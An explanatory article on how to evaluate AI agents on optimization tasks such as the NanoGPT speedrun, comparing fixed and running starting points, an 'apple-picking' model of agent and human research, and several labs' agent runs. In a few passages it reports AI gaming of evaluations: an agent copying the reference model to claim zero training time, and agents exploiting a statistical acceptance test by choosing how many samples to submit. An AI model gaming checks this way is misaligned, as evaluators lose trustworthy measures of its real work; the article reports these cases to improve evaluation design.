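# Fixed-start and running-start designs for evaluating AI agents on optimization tasks

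## Optimization tasks with a public record history, and the two places to start an agent

In an optimization task, an AI agent works under fixed rules to improve one measurable quantity, such as the running time of a program, a bound in mathematics, or the time it takes to train a small language model. Evaluators use these tasks to estimate how far AI systems can speed up AI research, since much of that research consists of making training faster or cheaper. On some tasks, people have already improved the quantity over months or years and published each accepted improvement, called a record, in order and with its code. An evaluator using such a task has to choose which record's code the agent starts with, and the choice changes what the agent's score means.

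A run combines a model, a budget, a score and a harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools, computers and instructions. METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, published a set of such runs in July 2026. Its harness gave each model four servers with eight GPUs each and tools for running experiments in parallel. It also prompted the model to continue until it had used a large token allowance, because agents often declare the job finished early. The budget was up to $10,000 over five days, covering both model calls and GPU time, and in most runs experiments used 70 to 90 percent of the money. The agent repeatedly edits the training script, runs it, and keeps or drops the change based on the result. METR's staff then re-ran the claimed improvements and scored each run by the speedup they could reproduce.

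### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR's task was the NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition that the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024. Competitors try to find the fastest way to train a language model to a given quality on one server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*). The training text is FineWeb, a public collection of web pages.

Quality here means a cross-entropy loss of at most 3.28 on a held-out sample of FineWeb. The loss is the average of −log *p* over the sample's tokens (word pieces), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of e^(−3.28), or about 3.8 percent. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 124-million-parameter model from 2019. Record #1 is the time Karpathy's code needed, equivalent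 to 45 minutes on the same hardware.

A run must reach a target loss, and its score is the time it takes to get there. *Progress over Points* (2025) keeps this scoring rule in its NanoGPT environment for agents and adds intermediate losses and a breakdown of training time, which an agent can use as feedback.

Contributors may change nearly everything else, including the architecture, the batch size, the low-level GPU code, and the optimizer (the rule for updating the model's weights). They may not alter the stream of training or validation text. Since the 21st record, they also may not add compiler settings that save a few seconds of training but require a very long compilation.

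To submit a record, a contributor opens a pull request (a proposed change to the shared code) and attaches the logs of the training runs. Because the loss varies from run to run, the contributor has to use the logs to show that the mean loss meets the target at a significance level of *p* < 0.01, meaning that if the true mean were above 3.28, results this good would occur less than one time in a hundred. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes a submission by three Yale students. After dozens of failed experiments, they added a small learnable gate to the model's attention layers, which let them cut 30 steps from the training schedule and lowered the record by 0.6 seconds to 81.2 seconds. Jordan validated the speedrun entries.

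The records are only roughly comparable with one another. Jordan and colleagues waive the statistical test for submissions that only make the same computation run faster, and records #23 and #24, and in all likelihood #22 and #25, turned out to have a mean loss of 3.281. Jordan thought one of his own earlier changes was the likely cause and let the records stand. The timing rules have also changed. The official history lists three times for record #21: 2.933 minutes originally, 2.997 after a change to the timing rules, and 3.014 after an update to PyTorch, the software library the code uses. Differences of a second or two between records far apart in the history therefore mean little unless somebody re-times both on one machine.

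### Training time and training steps

The competition also has a second timed track, which follows the same rules with a 350-million-parameter baseline and a target loss of 2.92. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes the optimizer track, also known as Track 3, in which the 124-million-parameter model, its architecture and the data stay fixed. Contributors may change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the learning-rate schedule and the initial weights. The score is the number of training steps (weight updates) needed to reach the target loss, and there is no time limit.

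The two scores reward different work. A faster GPU routine can win a record on the timed track but doesn't help on the optimizer track. An optimizer that needs fewer steps may win there even if each step is so slow that it would lose on the timed track. Because the optimizer track counts steps, evaluators also don't have to use the prescribed hardware. Prime Intellect, an AI company that tests agents on this track, ran them on H200 GPUs. According to its May 2026 report, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 held the track's record at 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990.

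Record numbers such as #12 and #78 belong to the timed track with the 3.28 target.

### The records up to March 2026

Progress on that track was fast at first. Record #3, in October 2024, brought the time to 24.9 minutes and introduced Muon, a new optimizer that developers of much larger models later adopted. Record #12, on 19 November 2024, cut the time from 7.2 minutes to 5.03, mostly by using a new library for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. By mid-January 2025 the time was just under 3 minutes. It stayed close to that until July, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds that autumn. By March 2026, on METR's count, 36 contributors had submitted 77 records and the time was 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

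Most steps are small. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), which covers a slightly longer stretch of the history, reports that the median record is 1.2 percent faster than the one before, and that 32 of 91 steps are below 1 percent. Contributors also build on each other's work. Eleven later records touch Muon again, and 10 of those came from other people.

For an April 2026 note, a METR researcher used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help classify each accepted submission by depth and origin. Depth meant how non-obvious the idea was. Upgrading PyTorch (#7) counted as shallow, a three-phase batch size schedule (#46) as moderate, a new way of feeding hashed pairs of tokens into the model (#62) as deep, and Muon as a breakthrough. For origin, an idea counted as imported if it came straight from a paper or library, adapted if it needed significant modification, and invented if it arose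 in the speedrun itself.

The first 20 records mostly imported or adapted known techniques, and Muon was the only invention among them. A third of the later records were inventions. Imported ideas account for a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ones for 3.0 and invented ones for 1.6, and these factors multiply to give the whole speedup, up to rounding. Most of the speedup came from shallow and moderate changes, which together made training about 21 times faster, but deep ideas such as #58 and #62 kept appearing late in the history.

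The labels are one researcher's judgement, made with a model's help, and another reader would probably place some records one level higher or lower. A more basic limit is that the history contains only what worked. Two prolific contributors later told METR in interviews that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

### The four records credited to AI agents

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a human. Small companies built all four agents for research and optimization, not as general coding assistants. The official history dates the first of these records to 11 September 2025, and METR dates the four to between late 2025 and early 2026. *Aster* (Bicker, 2026), a paper on the third system, narrows this slightly by reporting that only two other AI systems had contributed by February 2026. The times below come from the list in *N-gram hinted language modeling*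 (Brunborg, 2026), a post about an October 2026 result of 6.7 seconds.

| Record | Agent and company | Date | Main change | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #32 | Hiverge, Hiverge AI | 11 September 2025 | Distributed training, gating of skip connections | 159.4 → 157.5 |
| #60 | Locus, Intology | By February 2026 | Merged GPU routine for computing the loss | 106.9 → 105.9 |
| #69 | Aster, Aster AI Labs | Around February 2026 | Memory access in GPU routines | 92.1 → 91.68 |
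| #72 | Station, Dualverse AI | By March 2026 | Higher minimum learning rate, short sequences first | 90.96 → 89.76 |

METR rated all four as shallow to moderate, and as imported or adapted. Recent human records look much the same, and four cases are too few to show a difference, so METR did not conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people. Station's work also exposed a bug that people had missed for months, in which the compiled code silently ignored one of the configuration settings.

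These records are weak evidence of what an agent can do alone, because nobody outside the companies knows how closely people directed the runs, how much computing the runs used or how many attempts failed first. Evaluators therefore have a reason to run agents on the task themselves, and to do that they have to pick a starting record.

### Fixed start and running start

The frontier is the best record known at a given date. In a fixed start, every agent begins from the same past record, even if people have since beaten it. In a running start, the agent begins from the frontier at the time of the test. Neither name is an established term, and most evaluators who use one of the designs describe what they did without naming it.

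METR's July 2026 runs used a fixed start. Six models each began from record #78, a March 2026 script that trains a model in 85.56 seconds, although the public record was faster by July. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, from 2025, also uses fixed starts. In each of its 19 tasks, the agent receives the script of one past record and has to reproduce the next improvement.

Aster is an example of a running start. Bicker started it from the record at the time, 96.8 seconds, and in eight iterations it reached 95.2 seconds in Bicker's own test, a gain of 1.6 percent. Other contributors lowered the record in the meantime. On Brunborg's list, the record just before Aster's was 92.1 seconds, so Aster's entry improved the official record by only 0.5 percent.

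An agent's potential gain depends on the headroom, the improvement still available from its starting record. Nobody can measure all of it, but later records give a lower bound. If *T* is the training time of the starting record and *F* the time at the frontier, people have already shown that a reduction of 1 − *F*/*T* is possible. This is the known headroom. For record #12, at about 302 seconds, it is 72 percent when measured against record #78. For record #78, it is 5 percent when measured against record #82, set in April 2026 at 81.18 seconds. In a running start, the known headroom is zero, and any gain the agent makes is new to the public record.

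The trade-off comes from what each design holds constant. Under a fixed start, all agents get the same code and the same headroom, and are compared with the same later human work, so apart from noise, a difference between two scores reflects the agents and their harnesses. However, the agents differ in what they already know. A model whose training data ends later may have read the records that follow the starting one, and evaluators have found signs of this. A running start keeps every agent at the edge of what people have published, so there is no later record to recall. But the task then changes over time. An agent tested in March and another tested in October get different code with different headroom, and other agents may already have taken the gains that agents find easily. METR ran into the same conflict when it listed the properties of a good starting point. The start should be old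 enough to contain little work by agents, but recent enough that the model has not learned what came next. The record METR chose, #78, already included Station's improvement. Even starting from the newest record does not rule out all prior knowledge, since, as METR pointed out in April, a model may have learned useful ideas from published research that were never used in the speedrun.

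## How the starting point changes what an agent can gain

Two scripts may train a model in the same time, yet one may lack a dozen routine changes while the other needs a new idea to get any faster. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), both at METR, describe this difference with a small mathematical model in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, using the NanoGPT speedrun as one of their main examples. They compare an optimization task to an apple tree on which each apple is a possible improvement. People can reach every apple, while an agent picks faster for the same money but only up to a certain height. A low apple is defined as an improvement the agent can find, so height is always relative to the agent.

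### The apple-picking model

The share of all possible improvements that nobody has found yet is

remaining = λ·exp(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·exp(−r_H·x_H)

where

- λ (lambda) is the share of improvements within the agent's reach, between 0 and 1;
- x_H and x_A are the amounts spent so far on human and agent effort, in the same unit, for example thousands of dollars;
- r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and agents find improvements per unit spent;
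- exp(−*y*) means e^(−*y*), which is 1 at *y* = 0 and shrinks toward 0 as *y* grows.

The exponentials come from assuming that, for each small amount of spending, a searcher finds a fixed fraction of the remaining improvements. The λ term covers improvements within the agent's reach, which both people and agents use up, and the 1 − λ term covers the rest, which only people use up. An untouched script has a remaining share of 1.

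The value of λ depends on the task as well as the agent. Cunningham and Shetty guess that it is low for pre-training (the main training phase of a large language model), because each trial is slow and expensive. They expect agents to do better on tasks like improving prompts and harnesses, where trials are cheap.

### What earlier work leaves for the next agent

If λ = 0.6, r_H = 1 and r_A = 5, and the agent has an unlimited budget, the λ term goes to zero and only the improvements beyond the agent's reach remain.

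From an untouched start, the agent reduces the remaining share from 1 to 0.40. If people have first spent one unit of effort, the agent begins at exp(−1) = 0.368 and ends at 0.4 × 0.368 = 0.147. The absolute gain (the drop in the remaining share) shrinks from 0.60 to 0.22, but the proportional gain (that drop divided by the starting share) is 60 percent in both cases. Human effort multiplies both terms of the equation by the same factor, so it leaves less to find without changing the terms' relative sizes.

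Agent effort changes the mix of remaining improvements within and beyond the agent's reach. Suppose that 0.4 units of agent effort came before the test, in addition to the unit of human effort. The improvements within reach fall to 0.6 × exp(−1 − 2) = 0.030, while those beyond reach stay at 0.147. The next agent of the same kind therefore starts at 0.177 and can remove only 0.030, a proportional gain of about 17 percent.

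| Work done before the test | Remaining share at the start | After unlimited agent effort | Absolute gain | Proportional gain | Human effort with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 60% | 0.92 |
| 1 unit human | 0.368 | 0.147 | 0.221 | 60% | 0.92 |
| 1 unit human, 0.2 agent | 0.228 | 0.147 | 0.081 | 36% | 0.44 |
| 1 unit human, 0.4 agent | 0.177 | 0.147 | 0.030 | 17% | 0.18 |

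In this model, earlier agent work, unlike earlier human work, distorts a running start. The order of the work makes no difference, and more human effort afterwards doesn't remove the distortion. If people spent another ten units after the 0.4 units of agent effort, the next agent's proportional gain would still be 17 percent.

The distortion can even reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose an agent with λ = 0.6 starts from a record that only people have worked on and finds every improvement it can, gaining 60 percent of what remained. A newer agent with λ = 0.8, which can find all of those improvements and more, then starts from the resulting record. It can find only half of what is left, so it gains 50 percent and looks worse than the older agent. If both had started from the human record, the newer agent would have gained 80 percent and the older one 60 percent.

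A fixed start can mislead in a different way, because an agent that fails to reach the frontier from an old record may still be able to improve the frontier. In the example, an agent that begins from the untouched script stops at 0.40 however long it runs, so it never matches the record of 0.368 that people reach with one unit of effort. When the same agent starts from that record, it lowers it to 0.147.

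Evaluators can't observe these shares directly, because nobody knows how fast the best possible script would be. They see the percentage cut in training time, which can fall even when the agent's share stays the same. Suppose the untouched script takes 300 seconds and the best possible one takes 60, leaving 240 seconds to remove. An agent with λ = 0.6 removes 144 of them, cutting the training time by 48 percent. After one unit of human effort, the script takes 148 seconds and the agent removes 53, a cut of 36 percent. The agent finds 60 percent of the remaining improvements in both cases, and the percentage cut is smaller only because the 60 seconds that nobody can remove make up more of the total. A smaller percentage cut from a later record therefore doesn't show, on its own, that agents have less to contribute there.

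The last column of the table avoids this problem. It gives the human effort that would have had the same effect as the agent's whole run, and it stays at 0.92 units however much people did beforehand. That holds for any score that depends only on the remaining share, including in a variant that Cunningham and Shetty build on an equation by the economist Charles Jones. In that variant, efficiency grows as a power of cumulative research, so each further unit of effort brings a smaller percentage gain.

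### Small budgets, large budgets and repeated runs

At first, the agent in the example reduces the remaining share at a rate of λ·r_A = 3 per unit spent, compared with r_H = 1 for people. The agent leads early whenever λ·r_A is larger than r_H. Starting from an untouched script, the agent alone reduces the remaining share to 0.62 after 0.2 units, while people alone reduce it to 0.82. But the agent uses up its part of the tree and its curve flattens at 0.40, while people keep removing a fixed fraction of what is left. The curves cross at about 0.9 units, and people reach 0.14 after two units. METR calls the budget at the crossing the expenditure horizon.

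Earlier human work does not move the crossing, the point where people overtake agents, because it scales both curves by the same factor. With 0.2 units of earlier agent work, the crossing moves from 0.9 to about 0.35 units, and with 0.4 units, people lead from the first dollar.

For the same reason, running an agent twice doesn't double the gain. A run of 0.4 units takes the untouched script from 1 to 0.48, but an equal second run from there takes it only to 0.41. Two agents that work in parallel and pool their results do no better, since the equation depends only on total spending. By contrast, when people spend 0.4 units twice, they remove 33 percent of the remainder each time.

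Cunningham and Shetty also work out how to divide a budget. It pays to spend on the agent first, until another dollar brings the same gain from either, and then to spend only on people. The switch comes at

x_A = (1/r_A)·ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)·r_H)]

which is 0.36 units in the example. This has an awkward consequence for running starts. At the switch, the share of the remaining improvements that the agent could still find is exactly r_H/r_A, or 20 percent here, whatever λ is. If contributors already use agents as efficiently as that, an evaluator who starts the same agent from the current record learns how its search rate compares with people's and nothing about how far it can reach.

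### Assumptions that change the comparison

The claim that human work is harmless depends on people finding easy and hard improvements at the same rate, but they may well find the easy ones first. Suppose people find improvements within the agent's reach at a rate of 2 and the others at a rate of 0.5. After one unit of human effort, 0.081 remains within reach and 0.243 beyond it, so the agent's proportional gain falls from 60 percent to 25 percent. A late record would then be a poor start for an agent even if no agent had contributed to it, and a running start would understate the agent relative to an old fixed start. The speedrun's history partly supports this. Inventions became common only after the first 20 records, but Muon came third and shallow improvements were still appearing in 2026. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that people can direct their attention, and leave open whether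 this would change their conclusions much.

They also assume a fixed number of improvements for agents to find, although they expect that in practice each human discovery puts new ones within agents' reach. If so, a record that follows a human breakthrough could be a better start for an agent than the record before it, and the distortion from earlier agent work would fade as people added new ideas.

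Prime Intellect saw something like this on the optimizer track in May 2026. When its agents had to pass a novelty check before testing an idea, they didn't improve on the baseline. Human contributors later overtook the agents' best results. Claude Code's next run built on a newer human submission and went from 3,040 steps to 2,930. The first 50 steps of that reduction only brought it level with the human baseline of 2,990. The human work made possible at most the remaining 60 steps of improvement, and the agent also had its notes from earlier runs to build on.

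Improvements can also depend on each other in ways that a tree of separate apples can't represent. In August 2026 Prime Intellect ran 18 models on the same track, without internet access and from the same baseline script. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, then tested pairs of changes that each made the result worse alone but improved it together. One late retest saved 31 steps. Moonshot's Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record because a new normalization had made them useless. An idea that fails from one record may therefore work from another, and an agent's successes from an old start are weak evidence of what the same ideas would be worth at the frontier. Cunningham and Shetty regard the tree as a simplification of a search over a bumpy landscape, where agents are probably good at climbing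 nearby hills and worse at finding distant ones.

The equation is smooth, but real gains come in discrete steps, some of them large. Record #12, with its new attention library, cut the training time by 30 percent, and only an agent that starts from record #11 or earlier can make that gain. Moving the start past one such record can matter more than moving it past dozens of later ones, so a fixed start needs checking for big, easy gains just after it. Gains at the frontier are smaller, but a run may find only one or two. If an agent finds two improvements per run on average, independently and at random, about one run in seven finds none. A single run from a running start is then a poor guide to the agent's ability, even if the training time is measured exactly.

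Finally, the equation treats human and agent effort as separate. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people worked with a randomly assigned AI model to speed up a fine-tuning script. Participants with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what participants with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. So x_H no longer reflects human effort alone. A record that credits only people may already contain the improvements that an AI assistant could find, and an evaluator can't reliably tell from the official history. This weakens the running start further, because the equation fits best when only people have worked on the frontier, and that gets rarer with every new record.

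### Evidence for limited reach

The effects of earlier agent work described above depend on λ being below 1. If λ were 1, an agent could find every improvement, and the equation would reduce to a single exponential. Each unit of agent effort would then remove the same fraction of what remains from any starting point, and earlier work by agents would reduce an agent's gains no more than earlier work by people. People also would not overtake an agent that was ahead at the beginning.

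Cunningham and Shetty's main evidence for a crossing is RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which agents improved faster than human experts at first but then fell behind. Their other cases show that agents can improve heavily optimized code. AlphaEvolve, Google's coding agent, sped up a routine used to train Gemini by 23 percent. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept around 20, which improved training time by 11 percent. The argument that these gains are shallow rests on descriptions of what the agents changed. One of the largest speedups on the benchmark AlgoTune, 142-fold, came from replacing plain Python with calls to a standard numerical library.

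These cases are weak evidence for an equation because they come from different tasks, agents and budgets, and most are successes that the developers chose to publish. An agent that made a shallow change may also have been capable of a deeper one. Cunningham and Shetty don't estimate λ, r_H or r_A from data, and their summary of what agents could contribute by March 2026 varies from about a week to about a month of professional work.

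Newer results are mixed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test of whether agents can invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. The best attempts reached 15 percent of the human method's gain, even with thousands of dollars of GPU time. This is consistent with a low λ for inventive work, though the test compared agents with only one human method.

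On Prime Intellect's August task, by contrast, Fable 5 closed 82 percent of the gap between the baseline of 3,290 steps and a human record of 2,600. It saved 280 steps in the first 24 hours and another 284 over the following week or so. Claude Sonnet 5 saved 170 steps on its first day and 15 on its second. Both slowed down, as the model predicts, but Fable 5 had not clearly reached a ceiling after almost nine days. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, so the improvements Fable 5 can find may come largely from techniques already in the literature.

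A direct test of the model would start one agent from several records, some made by people alone and some that already included agent work, and compare the proportional gains. Cunningham and Shetty drew the curves this experiment should produce but did not run it. Most of the records made by people alone are old, so the agent may already know the later records that improved on them.

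## Running agents from a shared past record

Evaluators who choose a fixed start accept that risk so they can compare many agents on one scale. In November 2026, for example, METR (2026) placed Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Much of the evidence was Mythos 5.2's result on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, which METR (2026) had described in September as a constrained version of the public competition. That ranking is valid only if both models faced the same task.

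### The procedure

An evaluator who runs a fixed start should:

- give every agent the same script, and measure that script again on the evaluator's own machines
- write down which files the agent may edit, what it must leave alone and how it claims an improvement
- set one budget, in hours, money, experiments or tokens, and log the other quantities as well
- decide what the agent can reach during the run, above all the internet and the later records
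- run several seeds (independent repeats) per agent, and settle in advance how many there will be and which of them counts
- choose the human record that will serve as the upper reference, and keep it for all agents.

Evaluators sometimes skip the simple step of giving every agent the same starting script. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Fable improved on the solution from the company Hiverge. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on it, so they started from the previous best solution, Keller Jordan's airbench. Most of their gains came from shortening airbench's training schedule from 10.5 passes over the data to between 9 and 9.75. Each solution was run 200 times for the final scores, so noise is hardly a problem, but the scores still depend on both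 the agent's changes and its starting point.

The rules need the same care, because agents look for gaps in them. *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Neev Parikh of METR, describes an agent that altered the reference model and copied it over instead of training a model. This met all the criteria of the task with a training time of zero.

### Prime Intellect's August 2026 runs

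Prime Intellect ran 18 models on the optimizer track, for a total of 153 runs, and knew of no earlier public experiment at that scale. Each run had a server with eight H200 GPUs, and the longest lasted 8.7 days, or roughly 1,670 GPU-hours.

Each agent received the training script with the baseline settings, a rulebook and one message, which told it to work without stopping and to keep lowering the number of steps. The agents knew that a better method existed, but not what it was. They could see their own working directory, the training data and the installed software, and their only outside connection was to the model's API. Prime Intellect cut off internet access because it suspected that agents in its earlier experiments had focused too much on other people's submissions.

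To claim an improvement, an agent ran a command that trained the model eight times on seeds the agent couldn't control, and a frozen program accepted or rejected the claim based on the average loss. Prime Intellect added these restrictions after earlier agents had exploited the statistical test by choosing how many samples to submit. It also had a separate language model audit every run hourly, but stopped the audits after hundreds of reports showed no cheating.

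The score is the share of the distance between the starting script and the human record that the agent covers:

gap closed = (S − A) / (S − H)

where

- S is the number of steps the starting script needs, here 3,290;
- A is the number of steps in the agent's best accepted result;
- H is the number of steps in the human record, here 2,600.

Fable 5 reduced the step count from 3,290 to 2,726. The human record is 2,600, so Fable 5 closed 564 steps of a 690-step gap, or 81.7 percent. An agent that changes nothing scores 0, and one that beats the human record scores above 100 percent.

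The percentage depends on the baseline and the human figure, and Prime Intellect didn't apply the same test to both. The public leaderboard had accepted the baseline at 3,250 steps. Under Prime Intellect's stricter test it needed 3,290, and the agents started from that number. The human figure of 2,600 is a claim in an open pull request, which Prime Intellect used as reported. If the human script also needed 40 extra steps to pass the stricter test, the gap would shrink to 650 steps and Fable 5 would have closed 87 percent of it. The published percentage is therefore more likely too low than too high.

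The human record also keeps falling. In May 2026 the track's record was 2,930 steps, so Fable 5's result would have led the leaderboard by a wide margin three months earlier. If somebody lowered the record to 2,500 steps next month and the evaluator updated the formula, the same Fable 5 run would drop to 71 percent. The reference therefore has to stay frozen along with the starting script.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best run for each model. A selection:

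| Model | Harness | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Gap closed | Days | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Claude Code | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 | 811 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Claude Code | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 | 292 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Prime Agent | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 | not listed |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Kimi Code | 3,135 | 2,974 | 45.8% | 5.1 | 713 |
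| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | Claude Code | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 | 427 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Codex | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 | 963 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro (OpenAI) | Codex | 3,100 | 3,058 | 33.6% | 3.4 | 509 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | Claude Code | 3,120 | 3,105 | 26.8% | 2.0 | 213 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | Pi | 3,240 | 3,232 | 8.4% | 3.7 | 489 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Codex | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 | 185 |
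| Kimi K2.7 (Moonshot) | Kimi Code | 3,240 | 3,240 | 7.2% | 1.6 | 187 |

Only Fable 5, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 closed more than half the gap. The median model closed about a quarter, and seven models closed less than an eighth.

### Where the differences between models came from

Almost every model found the same ideas. The changes that worked were better preconditioning (rescaling each update using earlier gradients), limits on the size of weights and updates, a learning rate that stays high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training. Prime Intellect attributes the differences between models mostly to how they ran and interpreted their experiments.

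Weaker models dropped a family of ideas after testing one seed, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful normalization because of its own scaling bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline results on three seeds and used eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. They also retried ideas that had failed earlier. Opus 5 retuned one optimizer setting after the rest of its recipe had changed, and the result became its next record.

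The rulebook's estimate of the noise was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself instead of trusting that estimate, and these runs cluster at the top of the results. This shows that a fixed start can separate agents by how well they experiment, even when they all have the same ideas. Measuring the noise may not have caused the better results, since a stronger model would probably both measure the noise and perform better.

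Prime Intellect was surprised that the agents produced no fundamentally new method, and couldn't tell whether the cause was the models or the task. The task is a plausible cause because every saved step counts, and known techniques could still save many steps from a start of 3,290. Spending days on an untried method would have been a poor bet. People working offline from the same script for the same few days might not have invented much either, but the study has no such group. The result is good evidence that these models can combine and tune known methods, but much weaker evidence that they can't invent new ones.

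### How fair the comparison was

The runs had very different lengths. Fable 5 ran for three times as long as Opus 5, and two of the listed models had run for only 0.6 days. Prime Intellect launched at least three seeds for most of its configurations, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising one. A run's length therefore depends partly on how well it was already going, and the final table exaggerates the gap between the best and worst results, which was 230 steps after 24 hours and 514 at the end.

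Prime Intellect also publishes an equal-budget comparison at 24 hours, and some models rank differently there than in the final list. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro was third after 24 hours and Sonnet 5 was fourth, but they are seventh and eighth in the final list. Opus 4.8 rose from tenth to fifth. It saved another 162 steps after the first day, while Muse Spark 1.1 saved only 8 in almost three more days. Extra time doesn't help all models equally, so an evaluator can't work out the long-run order from one-day results. Both rankings belong in a report because they measure different things.

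Agents can also be compared on budgets other than time. GPT-5.6 Sol ran more experiments than Fable 5 but closed less than half as much of the gap. Prime Intellect found that Fable 5 and Opus 5 led whether it equalized hours, experiments or output tokens.

Chance affects these results more than the table shows. Two runs of the same model in the same harness typically ended the first 24 hours about 54 steps apart, which is 8 percentage points of the gap. Fable 5 led Opus 5 by 35 steps at that point, so first-day results alone are not enough to be confident which model is better. Fable 5's final lead of 194 steps is far too large for that variation to explain, but Fable 5 also had almost six extra days.

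Picking the best seed adds its own bias. If the scatter between runs is roughly normal, a typical difference of 54 steps between two runs implies a standard deviation of about 48. The best of three runs would then beat the model's average run by about 40 steps, and the best of six by about 60, so a model that gets six attempts instead of three gains about 20 steps without being any better. Choosing which run to continue after one day also favors runs that improve quickly at first over runs that would have gone further in a week. With enough money, the cleaner method is to run every seed for the full time and report the average next to the best. Prime Intellect said it couldn't afford that in a first experiment.

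Most models ran in their developer's own harness, so the table ranks pairs of model and harness. Kimi K3, the only model with two entries, finished 44 steps lower in Prime Agent and took less time. The difference in steps is within the scatter between two runs, so it doesn't show whether the harness matters. Running every model in the same harness would isolate the model's effect better, although that harness might suit some models more than others. Prime Intellect also changed the launcher during the study, including how it restarted stopped runs and how agents could start subagents. The company saw no major effect, but some models handled errors and restarts less well than others.

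The models' training data also ended at different dates, so some were trained on papers that others weren't. Prime Intellect chose to accept this. It had tried a few runs with a paper-search tool, and the agents were slightly more creative without it.

These weaknesses mostly affect comparisons between models with similar results. Kimi K2.7 was 230 steps behind Fable 5 after one day, which is a large enough gap to conclude, even with this design, that Fable 5 is stronger on this task. The order of the models in the middle of the table is much less certain.

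Percentages from different studies also can't be compared directly. Prime Intellect mentions NanoGPT-Bench, from the company Intology, in which agents work offline for about 2.7 days on one server with eight H100 GPUs and recover less than 10 percent of five months of human progress. This result doesn't contradict Fable 5's 82 percent, because the starting script, the human reference, the budget and the models all differ.

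### A ladder of fixed starts

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, by researchers at Meta and the University of Edinburgh, uses 19 starting points instead of one. The timed track had 21 records in May 2025, which makes 20 steps from one record to the next, and the researchers left out the step that came purely from upgrading PyTorch.

The score is the average result of the gap-closed formula over the 19 tasks, with the next record as the reference. The researchers reran all the human scripts on their own cluster so that both end points come from the same hardware, which is more careful than taking one of them from a leaderboard.

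Agents worked either without help or with hints about the next record, given as pseudocode, a text description or a short paper. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the hints and people checked them. The researchers tested four models from early 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) with five search methods, six combinations of hints and three seeds, making 6,840 runs in total. Each run could try 20 versions of the script, and each version had up to an hour.

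Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20 percent of the human speedup on average. With hints, o3-mini did best, recovering about 40 percent with pseudocode and 46 percent with all three kinds of hints together. Later records were harder to reproduce than early ones. These results are old and don't measure what current models can do, but the design is still useful.

Each task begins from a working human script, so an agent that fails at one record gets a fresh chance at the next. The researchers also had o3-mini build on its own earlier output, with all hints available. It recovered about 60 percent of the first speedup, 20 percent of the second, and none of the third. When it started from the human script, it had recovered about 60 percent of the second speedup. An agent with a single start carries its early mistakes forward, which is realistic but makes it hard to see which later steps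 it could have managed.

The average gives every task the same weight, whether people saved two minutes at that step or two seconds. Where the next record is only two seconds faster, a one-second timing error changes the agent's score on that task by 50 percentage points. Most recent records are small improvements, so a benchmark built from them would need far more repeat runs, or longer tasks that each span several records.

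### People and agents on the same task

The people who lowered the optimizer track record to 2,600 steps had more time than the agents, an open internet and each other's code, so measuring agents against that record doesn't compare them directly with people. For a direct comparison, an evaluator has to give both the same start and a comparable budget.

In 2024, METR gave human experts and agents the same starting solution for each task in RE-Bench. The experts eventually overtook the agents, but those agents are now two years old. METR later added the tasks to the suite it uses to measure time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) acknowledged that by January 2026 the suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

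Models have improved a lot since then, so RE-Bench's old result is no longer a reliable guide to what agents can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November 2026 evaluations of public models and concludes that abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. METR's updated suite includes much longer tasks than its old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

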